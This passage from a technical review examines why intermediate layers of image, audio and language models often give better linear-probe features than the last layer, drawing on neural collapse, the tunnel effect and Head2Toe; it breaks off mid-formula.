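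In vision models, the best position was usually the feedforward activation. In eight of the nine language models, it was the output of the second normalisation, $\mathrm{Norm}_2(u)$, which is the input to the feedforward network. In the ninth, Gemma3 4B, it was $W_1\mathrm{Norm}_2(u)$, a linear function of the same vector. The residual stream after a block was never the best.

The best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3, so Odonnat and colleagues tested a fixed depth of 60%. The table gives average accuracy over the 24 tasks.

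| Model | Residual stream, last block | Residual stream, 60% depth | Second normalisation, 60% depth | Best place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
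| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The second normalisation at 60% depth gained 2.44 points on average over the baseline and recovered 86% of the oracle gain. The residual stream at the same depth gained only about half a point on average and lost 1.1 points on Llama3 1B. Even at the best depth for each model, the residual stream recovered 39.3% of the oracle gain, or roughly one point. This is well below the 2 to 16 points that Skean and colleagues found, though the models and tasks differ.

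Changing the position without changing the depth also helps little. In all but one model, the best of the eight positions in the last block gave no more improvement than the best residual-stream layer. Most of the improvement requires changing both.

This result may arise because normalisation gives every token vector a similar scale before the vectors are averaged. Without it, a few very long vectors can dominate the average, and a linear probe can't undo that. Odonnat and colleagues did not test this explanation. Extra width might explain such a result in vision models, but it can't here because the second normalisation has the same width as the residual stream.

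The 86% figure is not comparable with the 42% that their fixed rule recovered in vision models, because the vision oracle could use a different place for every dataset. Here the oracle had to use one place per model for all 24 tasks, which is easier for a fixed rule to match. Odonnat and colleagues also chose the position and depth after seeing the results on these same models and tasks.

The gain depends heavily on the task. Eight of the 24 tasks involve classifying sentiment, such as whether a review is positive. The residual stream at 60% depth outperformed the last block on all eight, by an average of 3.8 points. On the ten tasks that involve identifying the subject of a news story, tweet or encyclopedia entry, it scored 1.2 points lower on average. With the second normalisation, the average gain was 5.3 points on the sentiment tasks and 1.3 points on the subject tasks.

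The next-token objective may explain part of this difference. The average of the last layer's vectors roughly represents the words the model predicts throughout a text, and those words should reflect the text's subject more than the writer's opinion.

The gains are large enough to matter in practice. With the fixed choice, Gemma3 4B matched GritLM-7B on these tasks, even though only GritLM-7B had been specially trained to produce text embeddings.

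### Peaks that move with pooling and pretraining

A survey of smaller models found much less uniform results. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) probed 25 language models, with 66 million to 581 million weights, on 13 English datasets. For each of 617 combinations of model, dataset, pooling method and probe type, it recorded whether accuracy peaked in the first, middle or last third of the network. About half of the probes were linear, and the others had a small hidden layer.

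Only 23% of the peaks were in the middle third of the layers, compared with 30% in the first and 48% in the last. But the last layer itself was the best in only 23.5% of a subset of 383 curves from encoders, which are models like BERT that use the whole text at once. The best layer beat it by 3.0 points on average.

The method of pooling made a large difference:

| Pooling method | First third | Middle third | Last third |
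|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Summary token | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Combined averages of two sentences | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

This difference also appears within classification alone, where 61% of the curves with averaging peaked in the first third, against 23% of those with a summary token or last token. Part of the overall difference could still come from the tasks, because Batra and colleagues used plain averaging only for classification.

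Averaging peaks earlier than the summary token because the word vectors differ between texts from the start, so their average can already help to identify the subject or mood in the first few layers. The summary token has the same vector for every text at the input and becomes informative only as attention adds information from the other tokens. Despite its early peaks, averaging beat the summary token in 96% of matched comparisons on classification, by 8.3 points on average, when each method used its best layer.

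The best depth also depended on pretraining. The earliest peaks were in T5 and its relatives, which learn to restore missing stretches of text. All 42 of their curves for classification and sentence similarity peaked in the first third of the network. In encoders trained to fill in hidden words, the median peak for classification with averaging over tokens was about a third of the way through. Odonnat and colleagues also averaged over tokens for classification, but their much larger next-token models peaked at 50% to 70% depth, so averaging alone doesn't determine the best depth.

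The gain from using the best layer instead of the last varied even more than the location of the best layer. In encoder-decoder models such as T5, the gain averaged about 12 points. In next-token transformers, it was only 1.6 points, but Batra and colleagues tested those models only on multiple-choice questions, where changing the layer made little difference for any model family. When layers score that similarly, which one comes out best is partly chance.

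These results make it hard to recommend one depth for every model, so Batra and colleagues built the Stable Geometry Index, a formula for choosing a layer without using labels.

### A valley instead of a peak

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues dispute the claim about middle layers more directly in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026). They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and two large text-embedding models. They mainly asked whether the models' vectors reflect what a text means or merely which words it contains.

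They first tested the models on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. When they averaged features over tokens, the success rate often dropped in the middle layers and rose again towards the top. Even in the upper layers, the models often failed when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two objects.

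A second test used linear probes to identify the original token from its vector. The probes' accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around mid-depth, then rose somewhat before falling again near the end. The middle layers had lost information about the exact words without becoming better at representing meaning.

On MTEB, Rizwan and colleagues found the same valley for classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and sentence-pair tasks. Scores rose through the early layers, dropped at roughly 40% to 60% depth and recovered later. In the embedding models, scores flattened out or rose slowly at that depth instead of dropping. The best layers were usually among the last few, but not always the last. The valley didn't appear in every task, since reranking scores hardly changed with depth and clustering scores mostly improved.

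The valley also coincided with the lowest entropy, where Skean and colleagues would expect the best features. One of the embedding models, KaLM, had a similar valley even though its entropy was almost constant, so low entropy can't be the only cause of the valleys. Together with the gains in Mamba, this suggests that entropy is a poor guide to the best layer.

Odonnat and colleagues found the best probes for Llama3 and Gemma3 near mid-depth, which also seems to contradict this result. However, their high mid-depth scores came from the normalised vectors inside a block, which did consistently better than the residual stream in layer-by-layer comparisons on the same tasks. Probes on the residual stream did only slightly better at 60% depth than at the end, and did worse in Llama3 1B. If Rizwan and colleagues used the output of each block, as most layer studies do, the two sets of results may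 be partly compatible. The two studies also used different tasks and languages.

The most consistent finding is that the last layer is often not the best. For the residual stream, a layer slightly below the top may be a safer choice than the exact middle.

### What predicting the next piece requires

In a next-token model, the last layer has a narrow job. The output head turns the final vector at token t, $h_t$, into a probability for each possible next token v:

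$$p(w_{t+1} = v \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_t)_v,$$

where U is the output head's table of weights. In a left-to-right transformer, this is the only use of $h_t$. Later tokens get information from earlier ones through attention, but attention in each block draws on the output of the block before it. No block comes after the last one, so no other token can use its output.

An intermediate vector at the same token can also affect the prediction of every later token. Training therefore rewards the intermediate layers for keeping information about the whole text, but rewards the last layer only for predicting the next token. Suppose a restaurant review breaks off at "then the waiter brought us the". The final vector has to favour words such as "bill" or "menu", and the reviewer's opinion of the meal matters little for that choice. An earlier layer may still need to represent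 the opinion, because the opinion will affect the sentences that follow.

Other training objectives shape the last layer differently. BERT is trained to predict a hidden word from the final vector at that word's position. A sentence encoder is trained by directly comparing the vectors of whole sentences, so its last layer should represent a whole sentence well. This agrees with Batra and colleagues' finding that probes on sentence encoders usually perform best near the last layer when they read the summary token or the last token.

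The T5 results are harder to explain this way. T5's encoder passes its output to a decoder, which predicts the missing words. If the probes were applied to the encoder, as is usual, even the last layers probed did not predict words directly. Yet the T5 models had the earliest peaks and some of the largest gains.

Audio allows a test of the same kind of objective without words. Cappellazzo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Listening Forward*, trained a transformer called NAPE on about two million clips from AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds. They turned each clip into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and cut a ten-second clip into 504 square patches. The network takes the patches in order and predicts a vector for the next one. Its loss is

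$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\cos(\hat{z}_{t+1}, z_{t+1}),$$

where N is the number of patches, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $z_{t+1}$ is the vector for the actual patch.

The target comes from a single convolution of the patch, so it is close to the raw sound. The top of the network must therefore convert features that identify the sound back into a detailed description of the next moment. For a clip of a barking dog, it must predict the exact pitches in the next fraction of a second, while a probe only has to detect that there is a dog.

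Cappellazzo and colleagues froze three sizes of the network and fitted a linear probe at every layer, using a smaller labelled part of AudioSet. They scored the probes by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a classifier ranks sounds present in a clip above absent ones, on a scale up to 100. The best layer was 2 of 12 in the smallest network, 6 of 12 in the medium one and 11 of 24 in the largest. The probes at these layers scored 18.9 to 20.4, and scores then declined steadily to the last layer by roughly 3 to 5 points, or about a sixth to a quarter.

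Cappellazzo and colleagues describe all three peaks as roughly in the middle, but layer 2 of 12 is close to the start. The decline after the peak is more consistent than the peak's position. The last layers become less useful to a probe even though NAPE has a small extra network between its last layer and the prediction, which was meant to let the main network's features differ from the target.

These curves support Skean and colleagues' argument, based on text models and the image model AIM, that learning to predict the next piece of the input makes the last layers more specialised. But the decline could have another cause, because there is no matching curve for an audio network with the same design and a different objective. The curves also cover only the labelling of general sounds. For keyword spotting and emotion in speech, Cappellazzo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, so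 those results don't show which layer is best for a speech probe.

Probing a better layer also closed only a small part of the gap to fine-tuning. The medium network scored 19.7 with a probe on its best layer and 39.1 after fine-tuning on the same labelled data.

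## Why would the last layers lose what a new task needs?

The best-supported explanation is that training an image classifier on class labels pushes its last layers to drop differences between images of the same class, and a new task may depend on those differences. This explanation relies on labels, so it can't account for language models on its own. It also covers only one of several ways a layer can become less useful to a linear probe.

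### Losing information and hiding it

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what later layers can contain. The mutual information $I(y; r)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the features r reduces uncertainty about a label y. It can't increase from one layer to the next:

$$I\big(y;\, r_{l+1}(x)\big) \le I\big(y;\, r_l(x)\big).$$

A linear probe needs the relevant information in a form it can use, and later layers often improve that form. This is why the raw input isn't always the best place to probe, even though no later layer can contain more information about the input.

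The theorem applies to a layer's whole output. A pooled vector, such as a summary token, is only part of that output, so it can gain information with depth.

Suppose every picture shows one object with a shape s (+1 for round, −1 for square) and a colour c (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The two are independent, and all four combinations are equally common. An early layer produces the features (s, c), and a user wants to train a probe for colour. This is what happens if later layers change the features:

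| Features | Information about colour | Best linear probe for colour |
|---|---|---|
| (s, c) | 1 bit | 100% |
| (s, 0.1c) | 1 bit | 100%, with 10 times the weight |
| s alone | 0 bits | 50% |
| (s, sc) | 1 bit | 75% |

In the second row, the colour feature has shrunk to a tenth of its size, so the probe needs a weight of 10 instead of 1 to give the same score. Engineers usually add a penalty on the squared weights to stop a probe from memorising its training data. Here that penalty rises from 1 to 100, so a strongly penalised probe will rely less on colour. Rescaling each feature before training solves the problem in this example, but in a real network the colour signal may be spread over many features and mixed with larger signals.

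In the third row, colour is gone, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In the last row, all the information is still there, but a linear probe can't fully use it. The probe's score is $w_1 s + w_2 sc + b$. The two red objects have features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two blue objects have features (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the scores in each pair add up to 2b. A perfect probe would need a positive sum for red and a negative sum for blue, which is impossible because the sums are equal. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four objects correctly.

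A later layer can undo this recoding by multiplying the two features, since $s \cdot sc = s^2 c = c$. A small non-linear layer can compute this product, because $ab = |a + b| - 1$ when a and b are ±1. The colour probe's accuracy then returns to 100%. Probe accuracy can therefore rise with depth even though later layers can't add information.

A low linear-probe score doesn't show which of these changes has happened. A non-linear classifier can recover recoded information, and rescaling may recover a feature that has shrunk, but no method can recover a feature that is gone.

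### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically every training image correctly. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and tracked the final-layer features of the training images. Write h for one image's features, $\mu_c$ for the average features of class c, and $\mu_G$ for the average over all classes. As training went on, the spread within classes shrank towards zero:

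$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{average}\big[(h - \mu_c)(h - \mu_c)^\top\big] \to 0.$$

Meanwhile, the centred class averages $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approached equal lengths, and the angles between them approached the largest equal angles possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approached $-1/(C-1)$. The output head's weights for each class lined up with that class's centred average, so the network came to choose the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call this set of changes neural collapse.

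In the toy example, a classifier trained on shape would treat colour as variation within a class, and complete collapse would delete it. Collapse also limits how many dimensions the network uses. The C centred class averages add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. A fully collapsed ten-class network uses nine dimensions, however many features it has.

Papyan and colleagues regard collapse as beneficial because accuracy on test images and resistance to deliberately misleading noise improved during the same phase, but those tests used the classes the network was trained on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives an example where collapse would ruin transfer. A network is trained to separate animals from objects, using images of five kinds of each. If it collapses completely, it maps every image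 to one of only two vectors. A probe for the ten kinds could then name only one kind per group, so its accuracy would be at most 20%.

Hui and colleagues found that in real networks, the features of training images often collapsed, but those of test images stayed clearly spread out. A probe for a new task uses new images, so it should lose less than the example suggests.

Hui and colleagues also ran a version of the example with eight classes from CIFAR-10. They saved copies of a ResNet-18 at several stages of training on animals versus objects, then fine-tuned each copy to recognise all eight classes. The more collapsed copies did worse. However, collapse grows during training, so other differences between early and late copies may have contributed. The experiment is also indirect evidence about probes, because they fine-tuned the networks instead of probing them.

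### Better separated classes, worse probes

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured the effect on linear probes directly. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different loss functions, eight networks for each, and then trained probes on the final-layer features for eight other datasets. To measure how tightly each ImageNet class clusters, they used

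$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. A value of 1 means that all images of a class point in the same direction.

The table gives five of the nine losses. Softmax cross-entropy is the standard one. Label smoothing softens the target labels, the logit penalty keeps class scores small, cosine softmax uses only the angle between features and class weights, and squared error trains the scores to match fixed targets.

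| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Probe on food | Probe on cars | Probe on pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

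Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average probe accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Tight clusters do help when the new task has the same classes. This is probably why the Pets dataset, which shares 25 of its 37 breeds with ImageNet, is a partial exception.

The losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased class separation from 0.562 to 0.770, and the car probe's accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Two networks with the same accuracy on their original task can therefore differ by 19 points on a new one. This is some of the strongest evidence that how a network separates its training classes affects probe accuracy, although temperature could also affect the probe in other ways.

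Recoding alone probably doesn't explain the losses. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the tests with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. In the toy example, this classifier would still identify colour perfectly from (s, sc), because the four combinations remain distinct. But on cars, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 28.9% with softmax cross-entropy to 9.1% with squared error. Uselis and Oh, who studied shifts between training and test data, report that intermediate layers generally kept their advantage with non-linear probes. Both results suggest that the useful differences had shrunk or disappeared.

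The damage also seems confined to the end of the network. Kornblith and colleagues compared features across networks and found that the loss function made little difference until about block 13 of 16. After fine-tuning, which can change the last blocks, each of the nine losses averaged between 85.1% and 86.4% accuracy. An earlier block should therefore transfer about equally well whichever loss was used, but this is an inference, because they probed only final-layer features.

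### The tunnel effect

Neural collapse describes the final-layer features, but the best layer for a probe is sometimes far from the end. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found compression over many consecutive layers. They trained three types of image classifier on 32-by-32-pixel images and fitted a linear probe at every layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, a probe for the ten CIFAR-10 classes came within 5% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. The paper calls the layers that build linearly separable features the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

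In the tunnel, the features of each class moved closer to their centre, and the centres moved apart. The numerical rank, which counts the directions in which the features vary noticeably, fell to about ten, the number of classes. This measure ignores any direction with less than a thousandth of the largest variance, so the rank could fall even if the information in those directions is still present at a smaller scale.

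Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had not learned. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank.

Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer, while the number of images seemed to matter much less. VGG-19 had a tunnel of the same length on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a much larger dataset that also has ten classes. In a simple fully connected network, the tunnel began at layer 4 at every depth tested, so adding layers lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor.

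The tunnel resembles neural collapse but starts much sooner. In VGG-19, the rank of the later layers fell close to the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, whereas the neural collapse that Papyan and colleagues described continues after the training error reaches zero. A small experiment by Hui and colleagues, whose result they call preliminary, suggests how collapse could later spread to earlier layers. In a network with three hidden layers, the last layer collapsed first and most strongly, and the first layer collapsed least.

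### Intrinsic dimension

Rank counts straight directions, but features can also lie on a curved surface that extends in many directions and needs only a few coordinates. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify a data point with little loss. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) estimates it with a method called TwoNN, which needs only each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and second nearest, $r_2$. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows

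$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d} \quad \text{for } m \ge 1,$$

where d is the intrinsic dimension. In a space with more dimensions, the two distances tend to be more alike. With N points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is $\hat{d} = N / \sum_i \log \mu_i$.

Ansuini and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension across network layers in 2019. According to *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), their estimates rose through the early layers, peaked and then declined towards the output. Uselis and Oh take this pattern as a sign that intermediate layers hold a richer set of features.

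The rise is weak evidence for that. The 2026 paper also describes a proof by Schulte and Rügamer that a layer can't increase the dimension of its input, under two standard mathematical definitions of dimension, if there is a limit to how much the layer stretches distances. This is a geometric counterpart of the data processing inequality. The estimated dimension can still rise if the ratios between distances change. Noise can also inflate the estimates, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out.

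The decline fits the compression in the tunnel better, but it could also occur because some features have shrunk too much to show up in a limited sample. Intrinsic dimension is therefore more useful as a description of compression than as a separate explanation for poor transfer.

*An unsupervised tour* also found that in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, two clusters of images, animals and objects, appeared at layer 97, while clusters for the final classes emerged only around layer 140. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that the choice of loss mainly affects the last blocks.

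### Why many large models have no tunnel

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, dispute that the tunnel is a general property of deep networks. They trained 64 image classifiers, most of them on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. For each new dataset, they compared the probe on the final-layer features with the probe on the best layer:

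$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy at the last layer}}{\text{accuracy at the best layer}}.$$

A value of 100 means there is no tunnel. These are averages from several of their paired comparisons:

| Change | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to training | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Shrinking the image less in the early layers | 64.9 | 84.4 |
| Going from 11 to 17 layers (VGG) | 89.2 | 69.4 |
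| Going from an 11-layer VGG to ResNet-34 | 87.2 | 62.8 |

Harun and colleagues used the last comparison to test the effect of more weights per training image, but that comparison also varies depth and design. When they analyzed all their results together, the number of weights per image mattered less than the training data. This conflicts with Masarczyk and colleagues' emphasis on oversized networks.

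The number of classes had the largest effect on r. Dividing 10,000 training images among 100 classes instead of ten greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 made relatively little difference. This supports the explanation based on class labels, because a network that must distinguish more classes has to keep more of the differences between images.

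The effect of resolution was less clear. Training on 224 by 224 pixel images instead of 32 by 32 changed r only slightly but greatly changed a measure that combines accuracy on the original and new tasks. Higher resolution seems to improve features throughout the network more than it helps the last layer in particular.

Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, with r below 80, and four had practically none. Harun and colleagues then tested eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 models had weak ones. The researchers propose that the extractor grows as the training data becomes more diverse, until it takes up the whole network.

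This seems to conflict with the ViT-B results of Odonnat and colleagues, where the last layers did badly on noisy pictures despite pretraining on even more classes. The new datasets may explain much of the difference. Harun and colleagues mostly used ordinary photographs of things like flowers, birds, pets and aircraft, and the ViT-B's last layers also did well on flowers. Diverse training may remove the tunnel for new classes of familiar-looking images but not for unfamiliar kinds of image.

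The two groups also disagree about what the tunnel layers do. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They then trained a new linear classifier to recover the first task, which reached 74.4% on the extractor's output but only 56.1% with the original tunnel in between. In a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, Harun and colleagues got the opposite result, reaching 57.2% with the tunnel and 52.5% without it. Evidently, tunnel layers that are harmful in a network trained on five classes can be useful in one trained on 50.

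### Changing the amount of collapse

Comparing layers can't show that collapse causes poor transfer, because layers differ in many other ways. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to change collapse directly. They first compared the layers of a VGG trained on ImageNet-100 and found that layers with more collapse transferred worse (correlation −0.60) but were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes (correlation 0.77).

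They then trained networks with an extra term in the loss. For a batch of N images, with each feature vector scaled to length one and written $\bar{z}$, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert \bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i \rVert.$$

The term becomes very large when two images have nearly identical features, so it keeps the images of a class from collapsing to a point. The method applies this term to the main network and adds a projector between that network and the output head. The projector's fixed weights, based on the equal-angle arrangement found in neural collapse, encourage collapse there instead. Probes for new tasks use the features before the projector, and detection of unfamiliar images uses those after it.

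Harun, Gallardo and Kanan report that reducing collapse in this way improved transfer, and that the full method did well on both tasks with several network designs. Together with the temperature experiment, this is fairly convincing evidence that collapse contributes to poor transfer in image classifiers. However, the projector complicates the interpretation because it also puts more layers between the probed features and the classification loss, which could improve transfer by itself. An intermediate layer of an ordinary classifier benefits from the same separation, since the layers after it can specialise in the training classes.

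### Which explanation fits which model?

Neural collapse and the tunnel effect work best as explanations for classifiers trained on a few classes and probed on other classes. In classifiers trained on ImageNet, a milder form of the same compression seems to affect mainly the last blocks.

Neither explains well why a ViT's last layers do badly on noisy pictures. Collapse concerns differences between images of the same training class, and a noisy picture of a dog still shows a dog. The last layers may instead depend on combinations of features that are reliable only in clean photographs. The experiments on collapse did not test this.

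Networks such as DINOv2 have no class averages to collapse onto, but training them to match their outputs for different crops of an image makes each image a little like its own class. The last layer may then drop whatever varies between crops, such as an object's position, because this makes the outputs easier to match. Kornblith and colleagues cite a similar trade-off from an earlier study of this kind of training, in which the best settings for matching crops were not the best for linear probes. None of these studies included the paired comparisons that would show how much this effect contributes to DINOv2's layer curves.

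The training objective can't be the whole explanation, even for labelled images, because Dyballa and colleagues found that the best layer was at different depths in a ViT and a Swin after the same fine-tuning. Harun, Lee and colleagues found that whether a network was convolutional or a transformer mattered little overall. Details such as network depth and whether the network shrinks the image early mattered more.

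Neural collapse wouldn't follow in language models even if every possible next token were treated as a class. The same opening words can have many continuations, so a model can't predict all of its training text correctly and never reaches the phase that Papyan and colleagues studied. Hui and colleagues also point out that networks trained for less than one full pass through their data, as large language models often are, don't collapse on their training data. The equal-angle arrangement also wouldn't fit, because it needs C − 1 dimensions for C classes, and the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary but final vectors of only 4,096 numbers.

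The model could still compress more loosely, giving similar final vectors to texts with similar likely continuations. That would fit the previous section's explanation, in which the last layer serves only to predict the next token. But the loss doesn't require the last layer to delete everything else. A reviewer's opinion could remain in the final vector as a small signal, like the colour feature scaled by 0.1, which would make it harder for a probe to use than a few blocks earlier.

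## Can a linear head on all layers match fine-tuning?

A linear head on features from every layer can match ordinary fine-tuning on average when each new task has only 1,000 labelled examples. Evci and colleagues showed this in 2022 with Head2Toe, which picks individual features from the whole network and trains a linear classifier on them. They also reported that Head2Toe beats fine-tuning on tasks far from the pretraining data, but most of their results for individual tasks contradict this. Methods that adjust a small part of the backbone have since outperformed Head2Toe.

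### Fine-tuning as a weighted sum of activations

Fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe even with only 1,000 examples, although adjusting millions of weights on so little data should make it overfit badly. Evci and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning mostly makes better use of features the network already has, instead of learning new ones. If so, a linear head with access to those features might match fine-tuning without changing the backbone.

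Their argument uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point by a straight line. Let $F_w(x)$ be one output of a network with weights w for the input x, and let $\delta_{ij}$ be the amount by which fine-tuning changes $w_{ij}$, the weight from neuron i to neuron j. If these changes are small,

$$F_{w+\delta}(x) - F_w(x) \approx \sum_{i,j} \delta_{ij}\, \frac{\partial F_w(x)}{\partial w_{ij}}.$$

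The weight $w_{ij}$ affects the output only through the total input to neuron j, which is $z_j = \sum_i w_{ij} h_i$, where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron i. The chain rule therefore gives $\partial F/\partial w_{ij} = h_i\, \partial F/\partial z_j$. Collecting the terms for each neuron i gives

$$F_{w+\delta}(x) - F_w(x) \approx \sum_i c_i(x)\, h_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \sum_j \delta_{ij}\, \frac{\partial F_w(x)}{\partial z_j}.$$

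To a first approximation, then, fine-tuning adds a weighted sum of the activations in all layers to the network's old output.

This sum is not quite a linear probe, because its weights $c_i(x)$ depend on the input, while a probe uses the same weights for every input. Suppose neuron j outputs $z_j$ when $z_j$ is positive and zero otherwise, and the network's output is v times neuron j's output. A small increase Δ in $w_{ij}$ changes the network's output by $v\Delta h_i$ for images that activate neuron j and does not change it for the rest. A linear probe has to give $h_i$ the same weight for both groups of images. This mismatch disappears only for the final-layer features, because the network's output is already a linear function of them.

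Evci and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the weights of the most relevant features stay roughly constant across inputs. They tested the accuracy of the resulting classifier but did not test this assumption. Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, avoided the assumption by training a linear model on gradients as well as activations. The gradients already vary with the input in the way the expansion requires, so their model is a local linear approximation of the network. The drawback is that gradients give the model far more features than activations do, because a gradient has one entry per weight and a network has far more weights than neurons. However, Mu and colleagues found a way to train the model without computing the gradients explicitly.

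Both approaches assume that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Neither can reproduce what fine-tuning does when it learns substantially new features.

### Adding one layer

Evci and colleagues first tried giving the linear head features from just one extra layer. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested it on VTAB-1k, a version of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues designed that benchmark in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) to measure how well a network's features adapt to varied new tasks with few examples.

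VTAB-1k has 19 classification tasks, each with 1,000 training images and between 2 and 397 classes. The seven "natural" tasks use ordinary photographs, for example of pets, flowers or house numbers. The four "specialized" tasks use satellite or medical images. The eight "structured" tasks concern the layout of a scene, such as the number of objects or the distance to the nearest one, and most of their images are computer-generated.

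For each task, the researchers joined the 2,048 final-layer features to a similar number from one other layer and trained a linear head on both. Choosing the extra layer with the best test results for each task improved accuracy by 3.5% on average. The best layer varied from task to task.

To measure how close a task is to ImageNet, they defined its domain affinity as

$$\text{affinity} = \text{accuracy of a linear probe} - \text{accuracy of training from scratch}.$$

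On pets, a probe reaches 87.4% and a network trained from scratch reaches 13.3%, so the affinity is 74. On dSprites location, where the task is to find the horizontal position of a simple shape, the probe reaches 40.4% and the network trained from scratch reaches 87.9%, so the affinity is about −48. The gain from an extra layer was larger for tasks with lower affinity (rank correlation −0.75).

Some of that correlation follows from the definitions, because low probe accuracy reduces the affinity and makes any improvement over the probe larger in percentage terms. Affinity still seems to capture something real, since the tasks with the lowest scores look unlike ImageNet, and scores based on a ViT-B rank the tasks almost the same way (rank correlation 0.91).

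Doubling the number of features might improve a probe regardless of where the new features come from. As a control, Evci and colleagues replaced the extra layer with the final-layer features of a second ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet from a different random initialisation. This did about 1% worse than using the best extra layer. The margin is small, and the comparison favours the extra layer because it was chosen from many by its results on the test data, while only one second network was tried. It's safer to conclude that a well-chosen intermediate layer helps about as much as a whole second network, at roughly half the computation.

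### How Head2Toe selects features

Head2Toe gives the head features from all layers. In a ViT-B, these come from four positions in each of the 12 blocks, including the feedforward activation, and from the embedded patches and the network's final outputs.

Head2Toe first shrinks each layer's output by averaging over neighbouring positions. If a convolutional layer has 128 channels on a 20 by 20 grid, averaging over 10 by 10 squares leaves four numbers per channel, or 512 in total. It then scales each layer's feature vector to length one, which stops layers with large activations from dominating but keeps the relative sizes of features within a layer. For ResNet-50, the combined vector across layers has between about 30,000 and 1.7 million features, depending on how much the averaging shrinks each layer.

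With only 1,000 training images, a head on so many features would overfit. Head2Toe therefore trains a temporary head with a group-lasso penalty, which adds this term to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2},$$

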